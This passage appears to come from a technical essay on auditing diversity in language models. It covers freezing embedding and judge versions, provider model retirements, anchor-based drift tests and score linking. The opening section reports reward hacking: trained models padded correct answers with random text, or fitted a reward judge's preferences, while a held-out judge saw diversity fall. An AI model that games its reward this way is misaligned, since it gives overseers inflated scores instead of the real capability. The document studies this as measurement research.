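An instrument can lose its value without changing if a developer trains the audited model to score well on it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that earned high rewards. Several teams now include diversity in the reward. *DRAGON* (2025), for example, uses the Vendi score itself to train diffusion models, which are commonly used to generate images.

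The easiest way for a language model to score high on diversity may have little to do with useful variety. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) rewarded a model for both diversity and correct answers to school mathematics problems. The model learned to give the correct answer and then add random text, which made its responses look different. The researchers tried counting diversity only to the extent that a response resembled the question, but the model learned to add random text that superficially resembled it.

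The score can rise even if the model produces no useful text. In one experiment, *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* rewarded language models in conversation for writing messages that moved away in meaning from earlier ones. Over three separate runs, the average distance between runs rose by about 0.26 on the dispersion scale because each transcript had degenerated into different repetitive nonsense.

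Developers can prevent the crudest ways of gaming a diversity reward. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives the reward only to responses above a quality threshold, and *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), which introduced the DIVER training method, caps the reward and restricts it to correct answers. These safeguards keep the answers usable, but they don't guarantee that a higher score reflects more variety.

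Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* using mathematics problems with several possible solutions. They wanted a model to find different approaches, such as an algebraic and a geometric one, instead of rewording the same approach. A judge based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 grouped the model's correct solutions by approach, and solutions in smaller groups earned larger rewards, for instance 1/√n each in a group of n. They trained a small model this way within DIVER, so only correct solutions earned the diversity reward.

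They then measured the average number of distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions, using both the judge that had supplied the reward and a second judge, GPT-5.2, which had played no part in training. GPT-5.2 had agreed with human labels on 85% of 80 solution pairs, while two human annotators had agreed with each other on 80%.

| Training of the model | Approaches counted by the reward judge | Approaches counted by the held-out judge |
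|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Reward for correctness only | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| With diversity reward 1/√n | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| With a smoothed version of 1/√n | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| With diversity reward 1/n | 1.71 | 1.49 |

With the 1/√n reward, the count fell by 18% according to the reward judge but by 38% according to the held-out judge. The smoothed version is more troubling for an auditor because, compared with training for correctness alone, it seems to have increased diversity slightly by the reward judge's count but clearly decreased it by the held-out judge's. All three diversity rewards gave higher accuracy on single attempts than the correctness reward, so a quality check would not have revealed a problem.

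Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to satisfy its judge's particular preferences. The experiment covers one small model and one type of task, so the size of the effect may differ for other models and tasks.

Rewards based on wording or embeddings did not reliably preserve different approaches either. DIVER rewarded differences in wording, but about 81% of the increase in those differences over the later part of training came from solutions that shared an approach. The method that rewards distance between embeddings left a 3-billion-parameter model with slightly more approaches than ordinary training did (1.85 against 1.79), but a 7-billion-parameter model with fewer (1.51 against 1.76).

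An auditor could not detect this problem by rescoring old outputs, because the score's relation to the variety it is meant to measure changes only in models trained on the reward. Auditors therefore need to know whether a developer used their instrument, or a similar one, during training. A public instrument that stays the same for years makes comparison easier, but it also gives developers a fixed target.

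## Freezing an instrument and recording its version

To keep an instrument constant for years, an auditor has to store or record everything that affects its scores, not just the name of the embedding model or judge. For example, two auditors can compute a Vendi score with all-mpnet-base-v2 on the same stories and get different numbers because their software handles long texts differently.

### From a text to a score

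Computing an embedding-based score takes several steps. The software first cleans each text, for instance by removing formatting marks. A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, and the software discards any beyond the length limit. The network turns each remaining token into a vector, and a pooling rule combines these into one vector for the whole text. Finally, the software applies the formula for dispersion or the Vendi score to the texts' vectors.

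The auditor can identify the network's weights by their hash, a short string that a standard program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single byte almost certainly changes the hash, so two files with the same hash contain the same weights. Recording the name is not enough, because the publisher can upload a new file under the same name. The tokenizer is usually a separate file and needs its own hash.

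The same weights can give different scores under different pooling rules. Suppose the network gives the two tokens of one text the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and gives both tokens of a second text the vector (1, 0). If the pooling rule keeps only the first token's vector, both texts become (1, 0) and their dispersion is 0. If it averages the vectors, the texts become (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), with a similarity of 0.71 and a dispersion of 0.29.

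Numerical precision usually matters less. Storing each number in 16 bits instead of 32 saves memory, and the extra rounding barely changes most embeddings. In a judge, however, the rounding can change which of two almost equally likely words it picks. Everything the judge writes afterwards depends on that choice, so the rating can change even at temperature 0.

A judge also needs a parser, a program that extracts the rating from the judge's written answer. If the judge writes that it considered a 4 but settled on a 3, a parser that takes the first number records 4 and one that takes the last records 3. The auditor needs a rule for answers without a rating. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes rescoring 1,498 responses with a harsher prompt. A content filter blocked three, and the researchers kept the earlier scores for those. Three missing ratings hardly affect an average of that size, but a filter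 that blocked a tenth of a newer generation's stories could change the average noticeably.

The table shows what a version record might contain for each kind of instrument. The labels and settings are invented examples.

| Component | Vendi score, version V3 | Novelty judge, version J2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | all-mpnet-base-v2, stored locally | gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, on OpenAI's servers |
| Proof of identity | Hashes of the weight and tokenizer files | No hash available; date of every request |
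| Preprocessing | Remove formatting marks | Remove formatting marks; one story per request |
| Length limit | First 384 tokens; log the share of longer texts | Full text; log any rejected texts |
| Prompt | None | Full text and hash of the prompt file, including the 1–5 scale and examples |
| Computation | 32-bit numbers | Temperature 1, low reasoning effort, at most 500 tokens |
| From model output to number | Average the token vectors, rescale to length 1 | Take the number after the last "Rating:"; retry once, then record as missing |
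| Sample size | 10 outputs per prompt | 10 outputs per prompt, 3 ratings per output |
| Formula | Cosine similarity, order q = 1, mean over prompts | Mean over ratings, then outputs, then prompts |
| Software | Library versions, hash of the scoring code | Library versions, hash of the parser |

The auditor can save this record as a file and print its label next to every score on the chart. Huang (2026) kept similar records in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, a study of 1.35 million answers from ten language models. The analyses in its supplement come with hashes of their inputs and code, the random seeds and the number of rows. Huang left frozen results unedited and stored later data separately.

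### The prompt as part of the version

People often edit a judge's prompt without thinking of the edited version as a new instrument. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, Zhu tested what such edits can do. Language models had to answer in a three-section format, and judges scored the answers from 0 to 10. Zhu had ChatGPT score the same eight stored Gemini answers with three versions of the judge prompt. The mean score was 0.0 with the first version, 8.0 with the second and 10.0 with the third. The judge marked all eight answers as breaking the required format with the first version, and none with the other two.

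These eight answers from one model show that a prompt edit can move a score across the entire scale, but they are too few to show how large such shifts usually are. They were the most overlap Zhu had between prompt versions. The generating models' prompts also affected scores. When Zhu made their format instructions implicit instead of explicit, the mean score under a single judge prompt fell from 7.69 to 2.75. An auditor who edited both prompts between two generations could not tell which edit had moved the score. Zhu recommends fixing the judge's prompt and model version and never pooling scores from different versions.

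Some edits have almost no effect. In one part of Huang's study, judges read a model's free-text decision about a moral dilemma and recorded which option it had chosen. Listing the options in the opposite order changed 2 of 2,269 labels from a Claude Opus judge and 9 of 2,304 from a GPT judge. But recording a stated decision leaves little room for interpretation, and wording mattered far more when Huang asked models for their own yes-or-no verdicts. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned toward "no" whether it was asked if it approved or if it opposed, with a strength of 0.70 out of a maximum of 1. A judge with that habit might answer "no" for most stories, whether it is asked if they are novel or if they are derivative.

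*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats typos, line breaks and synonyms as noise that a reliable judge should withstand, but regards reordering the rating criteria or reframing the task as creating a new instrument. For an audit, it is safer to count every edit as a new version and use crossed scoring to check whether it matters. Even a paraphrase can matter. Zhang and Yang found that rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly restored the spread of Mistral-Small 3.2's scores.

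### Why the output archive matters most

An auditor can store the scores, the embeddings or the texts themselves. Stored scores are enough to redraw the old chart. Stored embeddings also let the auditor draw smaller samples or change the formula, for example to a Vendi score of order 0.1, which gives rare outputs more weight. The auditor needs the texts to score the old outputs with a new embedding model or judge.

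Losing the instrument is therefore less serious than losing the outputs. The auditor could replace lost outputs only by rerunning the prompts on the old version of the audited model, which may no longer be available because providers retire audited models as well as judges.

The text of a model's answers can take less space than their embeddings, so there is no need to discard it to save storage. The models that Davey and colleagues studied wrote 2,337 characters per answer on average, so 100 prompts with ten answers each would produce about 2.3 megabytes of text. The embeddings of those answers from all-mpnet-base-v2, with 768 numbers of 32 bits each, take up 3.1 megabytes. If the embedding model runs on a provider's servers, the embeddings are worth keeping too, because nobody can recompute them after the model shuts down.

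The archive should hold the raw outputs from before any cleaning, since a later version of the instrument may clean them differently. It also needs refusals and empty answers, the prompts, the sampling settings, the exact name of the audited model and the date. If the budget allows, the auditor can archive 50 answers per prompt and score only ten, making it much easier to change the sample size later. Zhu arranged the data as a one-way chain from raw outputs to judge scores, processed records and summary tables, so that no later step altered an earlier file. One drawback of publishing the archive is that later instruments may be trained on it.

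### Downloaded weights, dated snapshots and aliases

How long an auditor can keep a version depends on who holds the weights. If the weights can be downloaded, the auditor can store a copy, check its hash and run it for as long as suitable software exists. The publisher can't withdraw or change that copy. The auditor also has to preserve the surrounding software, because a newer library may apply a different default length limit to the same weights.

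A dated snapshot such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13 is a fixed version that runs on the provider's servers. The date distinguishes it from other releases, but the auditor can't compute a hash of the model and has to trust the provider not to change it while keeping the same name. Huang reports a case in which a model's behaviour drifted under an unchanged identifier, and counts the date of each request as part of the measured system. Auditors can detect such changes with fixed reference texts, which the next section covers.

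An alias is a name that the provider can redirect to a different model. Google offers aliases on its cloud platform, Vertex AI, that always point to the latest stable version of a Gemini model. Aliases suit companies that want upgrades without changing their code, but they can let the model change unnoticed partway through a time series.

### How providers retire models

Both snapshots and aliases stop working when the provider retires the model. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, such as chat versions with names ending in "latest". Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons, and says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. A model that OpenAI calls deprecated still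 works until its shutdown date.

In April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down gpt-4-0613, gpt-4-turbo, the first GPT-4o snapshot and several others on 23 October. Another group from the same announcement went offline on 23 July as planned. In June, OpenAI set 11 December as the last day for the original GPT-5 snapshots. As of early October, the October and December shutdowns had not yet happened.

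If the auditor has kept an archive, six months is enough time to rescore it with both the old and the new judge. But that period is little guide to how long a judge will last. The main GPT-5 snapshot dates from August 2025, so an auditor who adopted it on release will have used it for 16 months. An annual audit would have to change judges after one or two rounds.

The notices can contain errors. OpenAI's April email listed text-embedding-3-small, the embedding model behind the main results of Davey and colleagues, for deprecation. The copy on OpenAI's developer forum, *Deprecation notice*, now has a correction saying that the model is not being deprecated. An auditor who had acted on the email immediately would have replaced an instrument that still worked. One forum user argued that embedding models should be long-lived and come with a year's notice. OpenAI's page also gives two shutdown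 dates for gpt-4-1106-preview, 26 March and 23 October 2026. A forum user reported that the model was already unavailable in April.

Google has given several retirement dates for its embedding model text-embedding-004, which it offered through both Vertex AI and the Gemini API, a separate service for developers. In May 2025, Google's *Model versions and lifecycle* page listed 18 November 2025 as the retirement date on Vertex AI. By August, Google listed the model without a retirement date, and by May 2026 it had set the date to 1 April 2027. For the Gemini API, Google's *Gemini Embedding now generally available in the Gemini API* announced a retirement date of 14 January 2026. In *What is the retirement date for text-embedding-004 model?*, a customer who had also received an email urging an upgrade by the end of October 2025 asked which date was correct.

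On the Gemini API, the model did disappear. In February 2026, a developer reported in *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API* that requests had begun failing a few days earlier, and a reply confirmed the retirement. Another user complained about having to recompute all embeddings. An auditor in that position could have moved to Vertex AI, which still offered the model under the same name, but would have had to embed some archived texts again to check that both services returned the same vectors.

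### How a frozen instrument ages

An auditor can keep the scores of old texts the same by storing an open embedding model or judge on a local disk, but the instrument may become less suitable for new texts. This happens if answers grow past an embedding model's length limit, switch to languages it handles poorly, or repeat ideas published after a judge's training ended.

The audited model may also become better than anything the instrument saw in training. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests this for judges fine-tuned on other models' answers. It compares an older, weaker group of language models, including Gemma 2 and Qwen2, with a newer, stronger group, including Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. On difficult mathematics problems, the older models solved 17% to 26% and the newer ones 42% to 50%. The judges saw one correct and one incorrect solution from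 the same model and had to pick the correct one. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge picked the right solution in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

They fine-tuned three base models in three ways, once on older responses and once on newer ones. These are the results for Ministral-8B with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of good and bad judgments:

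| Judge | Accuracy on older responses | Accuracy on newer responses |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 33.81% | 29.14% |
| Trained on older responses | 56.41% | 54.86% |
| Trained on newer responses | 57.15% | 59.15% |

Singh and colleagues call a judge future-proof if training on older responses prepares it for newer ones. They measure this by subtracting its accuracy on older responses from its accuracy on newer ones. Here the difference is about −1.5 points, and on the mathematics problems it was negative for every base model and training method. But even before any fine-tuning, Ministral-8B scored 4.7 points lower on the newer responses. Newer responses may be harder to judge, so the drop alone doesn't show that the training data had become outdated.

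Comparing two judges on the same responses avoids this problem. On newer responses, the judge trained on them was 4.3 points more accurate than the one trained on older responses. On the mathematics problems, retraining improved accuracy in every setting, by up to 7.6 points.

Backward compatibility is the reverse case, in which a new judge replaces an old one on older responses. The new judge was 0.7 points more accurate than the old one on these responses, though with some other training methods it was slightly less accurate. This helps auditors who want to rescore an archive with a new judge, but similar accuracy doesn't mean the two judges give the same scores. The new judge was still 2 points less accurate on older responses than on newer ones, even though the older ones had been easier for the untrained model.

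Singh and colleagues also continued training the older judges on newer responses instead of starting again. This made all three base models better at judging newer responses, but the effect on older ones was mixed. In an audit, a judge updated this way is a new instrument version. Judges also did worse on unfamiliar questions. The Ministral judge trained on newer responses scored 64.7% on new solutions to questions from its training and 59.2% on questions it had never seen. Adding prompts to a running audit can therefore change a fine-tuned judge's accuracy.

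These experiments used questions with a known correct answer, and nobody seems to have repeated them for novelty or diversity. The experiments are most relevant to learned classifiers such as the one in NoveltyBench. A general-purpose judge without such fine-tuning may age differently.

### When a constant flaw still permits comparison

Defenders of a frozen instrument can reply that an audit only needs to compare generations. A bathroom scale that always shows two kilograms too much still measures weight loss correctly. Similarly, an imperfect instrument should still reveal a decline in diversity if it makes the same errors every time.

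The argument holds if the errors really are the same for every generation. Suppose a frozen classifier compares pairs of answers, and a share p of the pairs truly differ. It correctly labels a share a of those pairs as different, but also mislabels a share f of the equivalent pairs as different. The score is the share of all pairs that it labels as different:

$$S=ap+f(1-p)=f+(a-f)\,p$$

With a = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a true fall in p from 0.50 to 0.40 lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.42. The score falls by a fifth less than p does, but it will always move in the same direction as p if a and f stay constant and a is larger than f.

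Freezing the classifier keeps its weights constant, but a and f also depend on the texts. Suppose the second generation writes longer answers, and the classifier more often mistakes extra detail for a different idea. If f rises to 0.3 for that generation, its score is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.54. The chart then shows diversity rising, although the true share of different pairs fell by ten points.

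Small changes in the error rate matter when the true change is small. If p falls from 0.50 to 0.48, a rise in f from 0.10 to about 0.13 hides the fall completely. Singh and colleagues found accuracy differences of a similar size between older and newer responses. A frozen instrument therefore provides better evidence of a large decline than of a slight one between two releases.

A constant flaw can also hide an important change. If an embedding model processes only the openings of stories, its scores can be used to compare the variety of openings fairly across generations. But the scores won't fall if the endings grow more alike while the openings stay varied.

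Auditors can check some of these conditions without a second instrument. For each generation, they can report the average answer length, the share of answers that exceed the length limit, the mix of languages and the share of judge outputs that the parser couldn't read. Stable figures rule out the most obvious reasons for a changing error rate. If the share of truncated stories rises from 5% to 60%, the auditor should introduce a version with a higher limit while the old one still runs, and score the archive with both.

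## Detecting an instrument change with fixed reference material

An auditor can't compute a hash for a model on a provider's servers, but can check whether it still gives the same scores to the same texts. An anchor is a fixed text or collection of texts that every instrument version scores. Because the anchor never changes, a change in its score larger than the usual variation between reruns must come from the instrument.

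Stable anchor scores, however, show only that the instrument still scores the anchors as it did before. If the audited model's stories grow longer than an embedding model's length limit, the scores of short anchors will stay the same and won't reveal the problem.

The auditor also has to know how much scores vary between reruns, and a single day of reruns may underestimate this. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) describes sending 70 prompts to several models five times a day on two days. Google's gemini-3.8-flash gave each prompt the same label in all five runs of a day, but one or two labels changed between the first day and the second, depending on which Google service carried the request. The model name stayed the same. The probability that two of its outputs differed at all rose from at most 0.09 within a day to between 0.18 and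 0.52 across days. An auditor who measured rerun noise only on the first day would have raised an alarm on the second. The alarm might have been justified, because outsiders can't see what changed overnight.

The researchers also ran an open model, Gemma 4 31B, on their own hardware, with software that keeps other requests in the same batch from affecting an answer. Repeated runs of the same prompt gave identical outputs across all 700 outputs collected over the two days. With this setup, any difference on an anchor is a sign that the instrument has changed.

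### Comparing stored and fresh embeddings

For a hosted embedding model, the auditor can embed a hundred anchors at the start, store the vectors, and embed the same anchors again before and after scoring each generation. The comparison needs a tolerance because the vectors may differ slightly even if the model hasn't changed. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, as *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) explains.

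*On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) reports that switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers moved the embeddings by a distance of only about 0.0006. If two vectors of length 1 each move by a distance d, their cosine similarity changes by at most 2d, here about 0.001. Dispersion is an average over such similarities, so it can't change by more than that. A different embedding model would normally move the vectors much further. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1, for example, are 1.41 apart.

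With a hosted embedding service, the auditor can embed the fixed reference texts (anchors) on several days and set the tolerance slightly above the largest distance between repeated vectors for the same text. If a new vector is later farther than that from the original, the next step is to compare the similarities between anchors with their earlier values. If those similarities haven't changed, the vectors have only rotated together, and the diversity scores remain comparable as long as the auditor doesn't mix old and new vectors in one set.

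Some hosted language models also return the log probability of each word they write. These values vary between reruns too, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) could use simple statistics to detect a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the cost of the requests as a third criterion beside false alarms and missed changes, because few people will run an expensive check often. Both methods detect a change in the model, but the auditor has to have the judge rate anchors to find out whether the change affects its novelty ratings.

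### Betting that the judge has changed

In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li presents a test of judges for companies that monitor a product continuously. A judge rates a sample of the product's answers, and a monitor raises an alarm when the ratings fall. The company then needs to know whether the product got worse or the judge became stricter. In a diversity audit, the audited model takes the place of the product.

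Before monitoring starts, the company sets aside 200 answers that people have already rated. These are the anchors. For every five answers in the stream, the current judge also rates one anchor, chosen at random. Let y be the judge's rating and h the human rating, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap statistic is

$$g=\frac{y-h+1}{2}$$

so 0.5 means that the judge and people agree. They don't have to agree at the start. The original judge's average gap over all anchors becomes the baseline g₀, and the test looks for departures from it.

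A single departure could be noise, so Li accumulates evidence by betting imaginary money. One account starts with 1 unit and bets that the judge has become stricter. Each anchor rating multiplies the money in it by

$$1+\lambda\,(g_0-g)$$

where λ is the size of the bet. If the judge hasn't changed, g averages g₀, so the multiplier averages 1 and no betting strategy has an expected profit. The size of the bet may depend on earlier anchor ratings but not on the current one, and an upper limit keeps the account from going below zero. A second account bets that the judge has become more lenient.

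In a fair game of this kind, the chance that an account ever reaches 100 times its starting amount is at most 1 in 100, however long the game lasts. This follows from a theorem by Jean Ville. In Li's main data set, the judge rates five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, and each quality has two accounts. If an alarm is raised when any of the ten accounts reaches 100 times its starting amount, the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%. In general, the threshold for R qualities and a permitted false-alarm rate α is 2R/α times the starting amount.

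Here is a short run for one quality, with a baseline of 0.55 and, for simplicity, a constant bet of λ = 2:

| Anchor | Human rating | Current judge | Gap g | Multiplier | Money in the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.30 | 1.54 |

On average, the original judge rated anchors 0.10 higher than people did, and the current judge rates these four 0.025 lower. The evidence is still weak after four anchors. If the same four gaps keep repeating, the account passes 100 at the 42nd anchor, after about 210 answers.

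The company uses a separate rule to attribute an alarm to the product or the judge. When the monitor raises an alarm, the company waits for a guard window, for example 300 more answers. If the anchors have raised an alarm by the end of the window, the company concludes that the judge changed. Otherwise, it concludes that the product got worse. The company waits because a stricter judge also lowers the product's ratings, and the monitor may react before the anchors have produced enough evidence. If both changed, the company still attributes the alarm to the judge, since ratings from a changed judge can't show whether the product also got worse.

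### How well the test worked

Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 items with real judge ratings, using either assistant answers from a data set called HelpSteer2 or summaries from one called TL;DR. The judge changed at item 300. In one experiment, gemini-3.5-flash replaced gemini-3.1-pro, which raised most ratings slightly, by at most 0.07. In the other, the model stayed the same but received a stricter prompt. Half of the runs with the stricter prompt also included a real decline in the product. These are the results with 200 anchors and a guard window of 300:

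| Change of judge | Texts | Runs | Blamed on the judge | Blamed on the product | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | HelpSteer2 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| New model | TL;DR | 60 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Stricter prompt | HelpSteer2 | 120 | 110 | 10 | 0 |
| Stricter prompt | TL;DR | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros for the new model are weak evidence because the monitor only reacts to falling ratings. The new model was more lenient, so it could hardly have triggered a false alarm about the product. The stricter prompt is a better test because it lowers ratings. On HelpSteer2, shortening the guard window from 300 to 50 would have raised wrong verdicts from 10 to 29.

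The number of anchor ratings also matters. With 50 anchors and one anchor rating per 20 answers, the test detected the new model in only 4 of 60 runs on each data set.

For comparison, Li applied an ordinary z-test to the anchor ratings after every new observation. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of the unchanged TL;DR streams, because it carried a 5% risk of a false alarm each time and Li ran it hundreds of times. The betting test raised a false alarm in 2 of 60 unchanged streams on each data set.

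A diversity audit with one round per release needs far fewer tests, but ten independent rounds, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, still have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. An auditor can avoid this by carrying the accounts over between rounds instead of resetting them to 1.

The test detects only a change in the average gap, and this limitation matters for novelty ratings. An order change that raises some ratings and lowers others equally would leave the accounts near their starting amounts and go undetected. The test is also slow to detect a change confined to one topic, because all topics share the same accounts.

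Human ratings of novelty are expensive and go out of date as ideas become familiar, so Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time. An auditor who only wants to detect a change could use the old judge's stored ratings instead, since the calculation only needs a fixed number for each anchor. With human ratings, the auditor can also tell which version of the judge is closer to people's judgments.

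### Checks before and after an upgrade

Sunkavalli used a simpler check in the study of Portuguese and English essays. Twelve essays were used only to confirm that each judge was still the same model. Every judge scored them at temperature 0 at the start of data collection, at the end of the first day, and at the end of collection. Sunkavalli planned to stop and discard the affected data if a judge's scores on these essays shifted.

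The check revealed that all 12 requests to Claude Sonnet 4 had failed because its provider had restricted access to it, but it did not detect a silent change. The judge had completed only one round, minutes before its last Portuguese score, so nothing confirmed that it had been the same model at the start. An auditor therefore needs matching anchor scores from before and after scoring a generation.

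Sunkavalli also used the scores already collected to test how many essays it takes to detect an upgrade. Both versions score the same essays, and a paired t-test checks whether the average difference is zero. With 20 essays, the test detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, a shift of 19 points on the 1,000-point scale, took about 100 essays. The differences for individual essays had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, depending on the version change. The average over 20 essays therefore has a standard error of 11 to 23 points, which is large enough to hide a shift of 19 points but not one of 133.

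Checking agreement with human scores was a less sensitive alternative. With 20 essays, this check detected the 133-point shift 77% of the time, and it could not show whether the new judge was stricter or more lenient.

A test of the average can still miss changes in order or resolution. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls that looks for all three kinds of change before the new judge scores anything important. Their 48 anchors are research proposals: 12 sound ones, 12 with known flaws and 24 ordinary ones. The auditor asks these questions in order:

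| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new judge still distinguish texts? | More than half of its scores are identical, or sound and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Do not use it |
| Has the order changed? | The versions' rankings agree less with each other than each version's does with its own rerun | Rescore everything, or keep the old judge |
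| Has only the scale moved? | More than 10% of anchors cross the line between acceptance and rejection | Fit a conversion on the anchors |

The last warning sign applies only if the judge makes accept-or-reject decisions. An auditor who plots average novelty would need a different one, such as a shift in the average large enough to change a conclusion.

Zhang and Yang chose these thresholds by convention and formalised them after seeing much of their data, so two later tests provide better evidence. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, sound and flawed anchors were still 3.11 standard deviations apart, but 12.5% of anchors crossed the acceptance line. When DeepSeek's larger v4 model replaced the smaller one, the gap was 2.12 standard deviations and 16.7% of anchors crossed. Both results met Zhang and Yang's rule for recommending a conversion. They then scored 220 more proposals with the GPT pair,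 and 33% crossed the line, which confirmed the need for a conversion. They did not run a larger check on the DeepSeek pair.

These tests did not apply the question about order, which might have changed the advice. On the GPT anchors, the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.85, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 between reruns of the same version. Following the second row of the table literally would have meant rescoring everything, which an auditor with an output archive can usually do anyway.

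The anchors also did not reliably measure the size of a shift. The new GPT judge was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the anchors and 0.73 stricter on the larger set. For Gemma, the shift was larger on the anchors, at 0.30 compared with 0.11 on the larger set. An auditor can therefore use anchors to decide whether to act, but needs crossed scoring of the archive to measure how much the chart has moved.

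### Choosing anchors and keeping them secret

Anchors need to resemble the outputs under audit, since a judge that works on code may fail on research proposals. They also need to leave room for scores to move. If the old judge gives a story 1 on a 1-to-5 scale, a stricter judge can't score it lower.

The choice of anchor also matters in many benchmarks that rank language models, where "anchor" means a single reference model whose answers a judge compares with every other model's. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tried 22 reference models on 750 prompts and compared each resulting ranking with one based on comparing every pair of models directly. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rank correlation was 0.957 for the best reference model, Gemma 3 27B, and 0.818 for the worst, OpenAI's o3, which was also the strongest model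 in the test. o3 beat all the other models on about 500 prompts, so those prompts could not be used to rank the others.

By analogy, most anchor texts should have middling novelty, so that a shift in either direction would show. Zhang and Yang's audit also needs some clearly strong and clearly weak texts to check whether the judge can still separate them. When they selected eight anchors at random, 62% of the selections had no sound text or no flawed text, which made that check impossible. With planned selections of 16 to 24 anchors, the two healthy pairs of open judges nearly always received the same verdict as with all 48.

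Don-Yehiya and colleagues add that a reference model has to be replaced with a stronger one as the competing models improve. Anchor texts have a similar problem if later models write longer or more elaborate answers. An auditor can add new anchors while the current instrument version still runs, and keep the old ones. Replacing the whole set at once would leave no shared anchors for comparison with earlier versions.

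Anchors become unreliable if a later judge was trained on them. A judge trained on the anchors and their published scores might reproduce those scores even though its ratings of other texts have changed. The auditor would then see stable anchor scores alongside falling diversity scores, and wrongly attribute the fall to the audited model. Training on an anchor can also change the score the judge gives it, which causes a false alarm if the judge's ratings of other texts have not changed.

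Tests for such leakage are weak. Sunkavalli gave 11 of the judges the first 150 words of essays and compared their continuations with the originals. None of the 22 combinations of judge and essay collection showed signs of memorisation, but Sunkavalli notes that this test can miss it. A judge may remember what an essay is about without being able to recite it. Asking the judge directly is also unreliable. In Zhang and Yang's study, Gemma 3 claimed to recognise proposals but could not identify them 36% of the time. Disguising the titles in that study cut verified recognition from 29% to 3%.

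The safest precaution is to keep some anchors unpublished. A hosted judge's provider still receives the texts, but the auditor never has to send the human ratings or earlier scores. If the published anchors' scores stay stable while the unpublished ones' scores shift, the judge may have learned the published anchors.

### Anchor collections for diversity scores

Single texts are enough to check novelty ratings, but checking dispersion and the Vendi score requires fixed collections with a known amount of variety. Comparing the vectors of single texts can show that an embedding model has changed, but not whether more varied sets still score higher.

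One possible design, though not an established method, uses four collections of 100 texts each, containing 5, 20, 50 and 100 distinct ideas. The first might tell each of five story plots in 20 different wordings, and the last would tell 100 plots once each. The collections need the same mix of lengths, formats and styles so that they differ only in the number of ideas. People should write the texts, or at least check them, because a language model asked for different plots may produce variations on one.

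Suppose the old embedding model gives two texts a similarity of 0.8 if they share an idea and 0.3 if they don't. New model B adds a shared component to every vector, which raises these values to 0.91 and 0.7. New model C hardly responds to ideas and gives 0.35 and 0.3. The Vendi scores would be:

| Distinct ideas among 100 texts | Old model | New model B | New model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.9 | 3.8 | 42.3 |
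| 20 | 24.8 | 5.5 | 44.1 |
| 50 | 36.1 | 6.5 | 44.6 |
| 100 | 44.8 | 7.2 | 44.8 |

With model B, every score is much lower, but more ideas still produce a clearly higher score. With model C, the score barely rises from the least varied collection to the most varied, so a collapse from 100 ideas to 5 would hardly show on the chart. An auditor who had only the most varied collection would have missed the problem with model C, because the old model and model C both give that collection 44.8.

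A second ladder can do the same for style. Every rung might contain the same 100 ideas, written in 1, 5 or 20 styles. If a new embedding model responds less to topic and more to style, the topic ladder becomes flatter and the style ladder steeper, so the auditor knows that generations may change rank.

Each collection should have as many texts as each set in the audit. Ten texts drawn at random from the 50-idea rung average fewer than one pair that shares an idea, so they look almost like ten from the 100-idea rung. For an audit with ten outputs per prompt, collections of ten texts with 1, 2, 5 or 10 ideas would be more informative. The auditor would need many collections for each rung, on different subjects, because the score of a single set of ten depends heavily on which ideas it contains.

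Collections with equal numbers of texts per idea also don't test whether the instrument detects the loss of rare outputs. Another pair of collections, modelled on the earlier example of 100 jokes, could test this. One would have 97 texts on a single idea and three on rare ones, and the other would have all 100 on the single idea. An instrument version that gives both nearly the same score can't detect such a loss.

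## Linking scores from old and new instruments

An auditor can use anchor scores to detect that a judge or embedding model has changed, but continuing the chart also requires converting new scores to the old scale. If one generation scored 40 under the old version and the next scores 27 under the new one, the auditor needs to know what 27 would have been on the old scale. Linking means estimating a function that makes this conversion. Testing organisations face the same task whenever they replace an exam with a new edition, and some of their methods carry over to diversity audits.

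### Scoring an overlap with both versions

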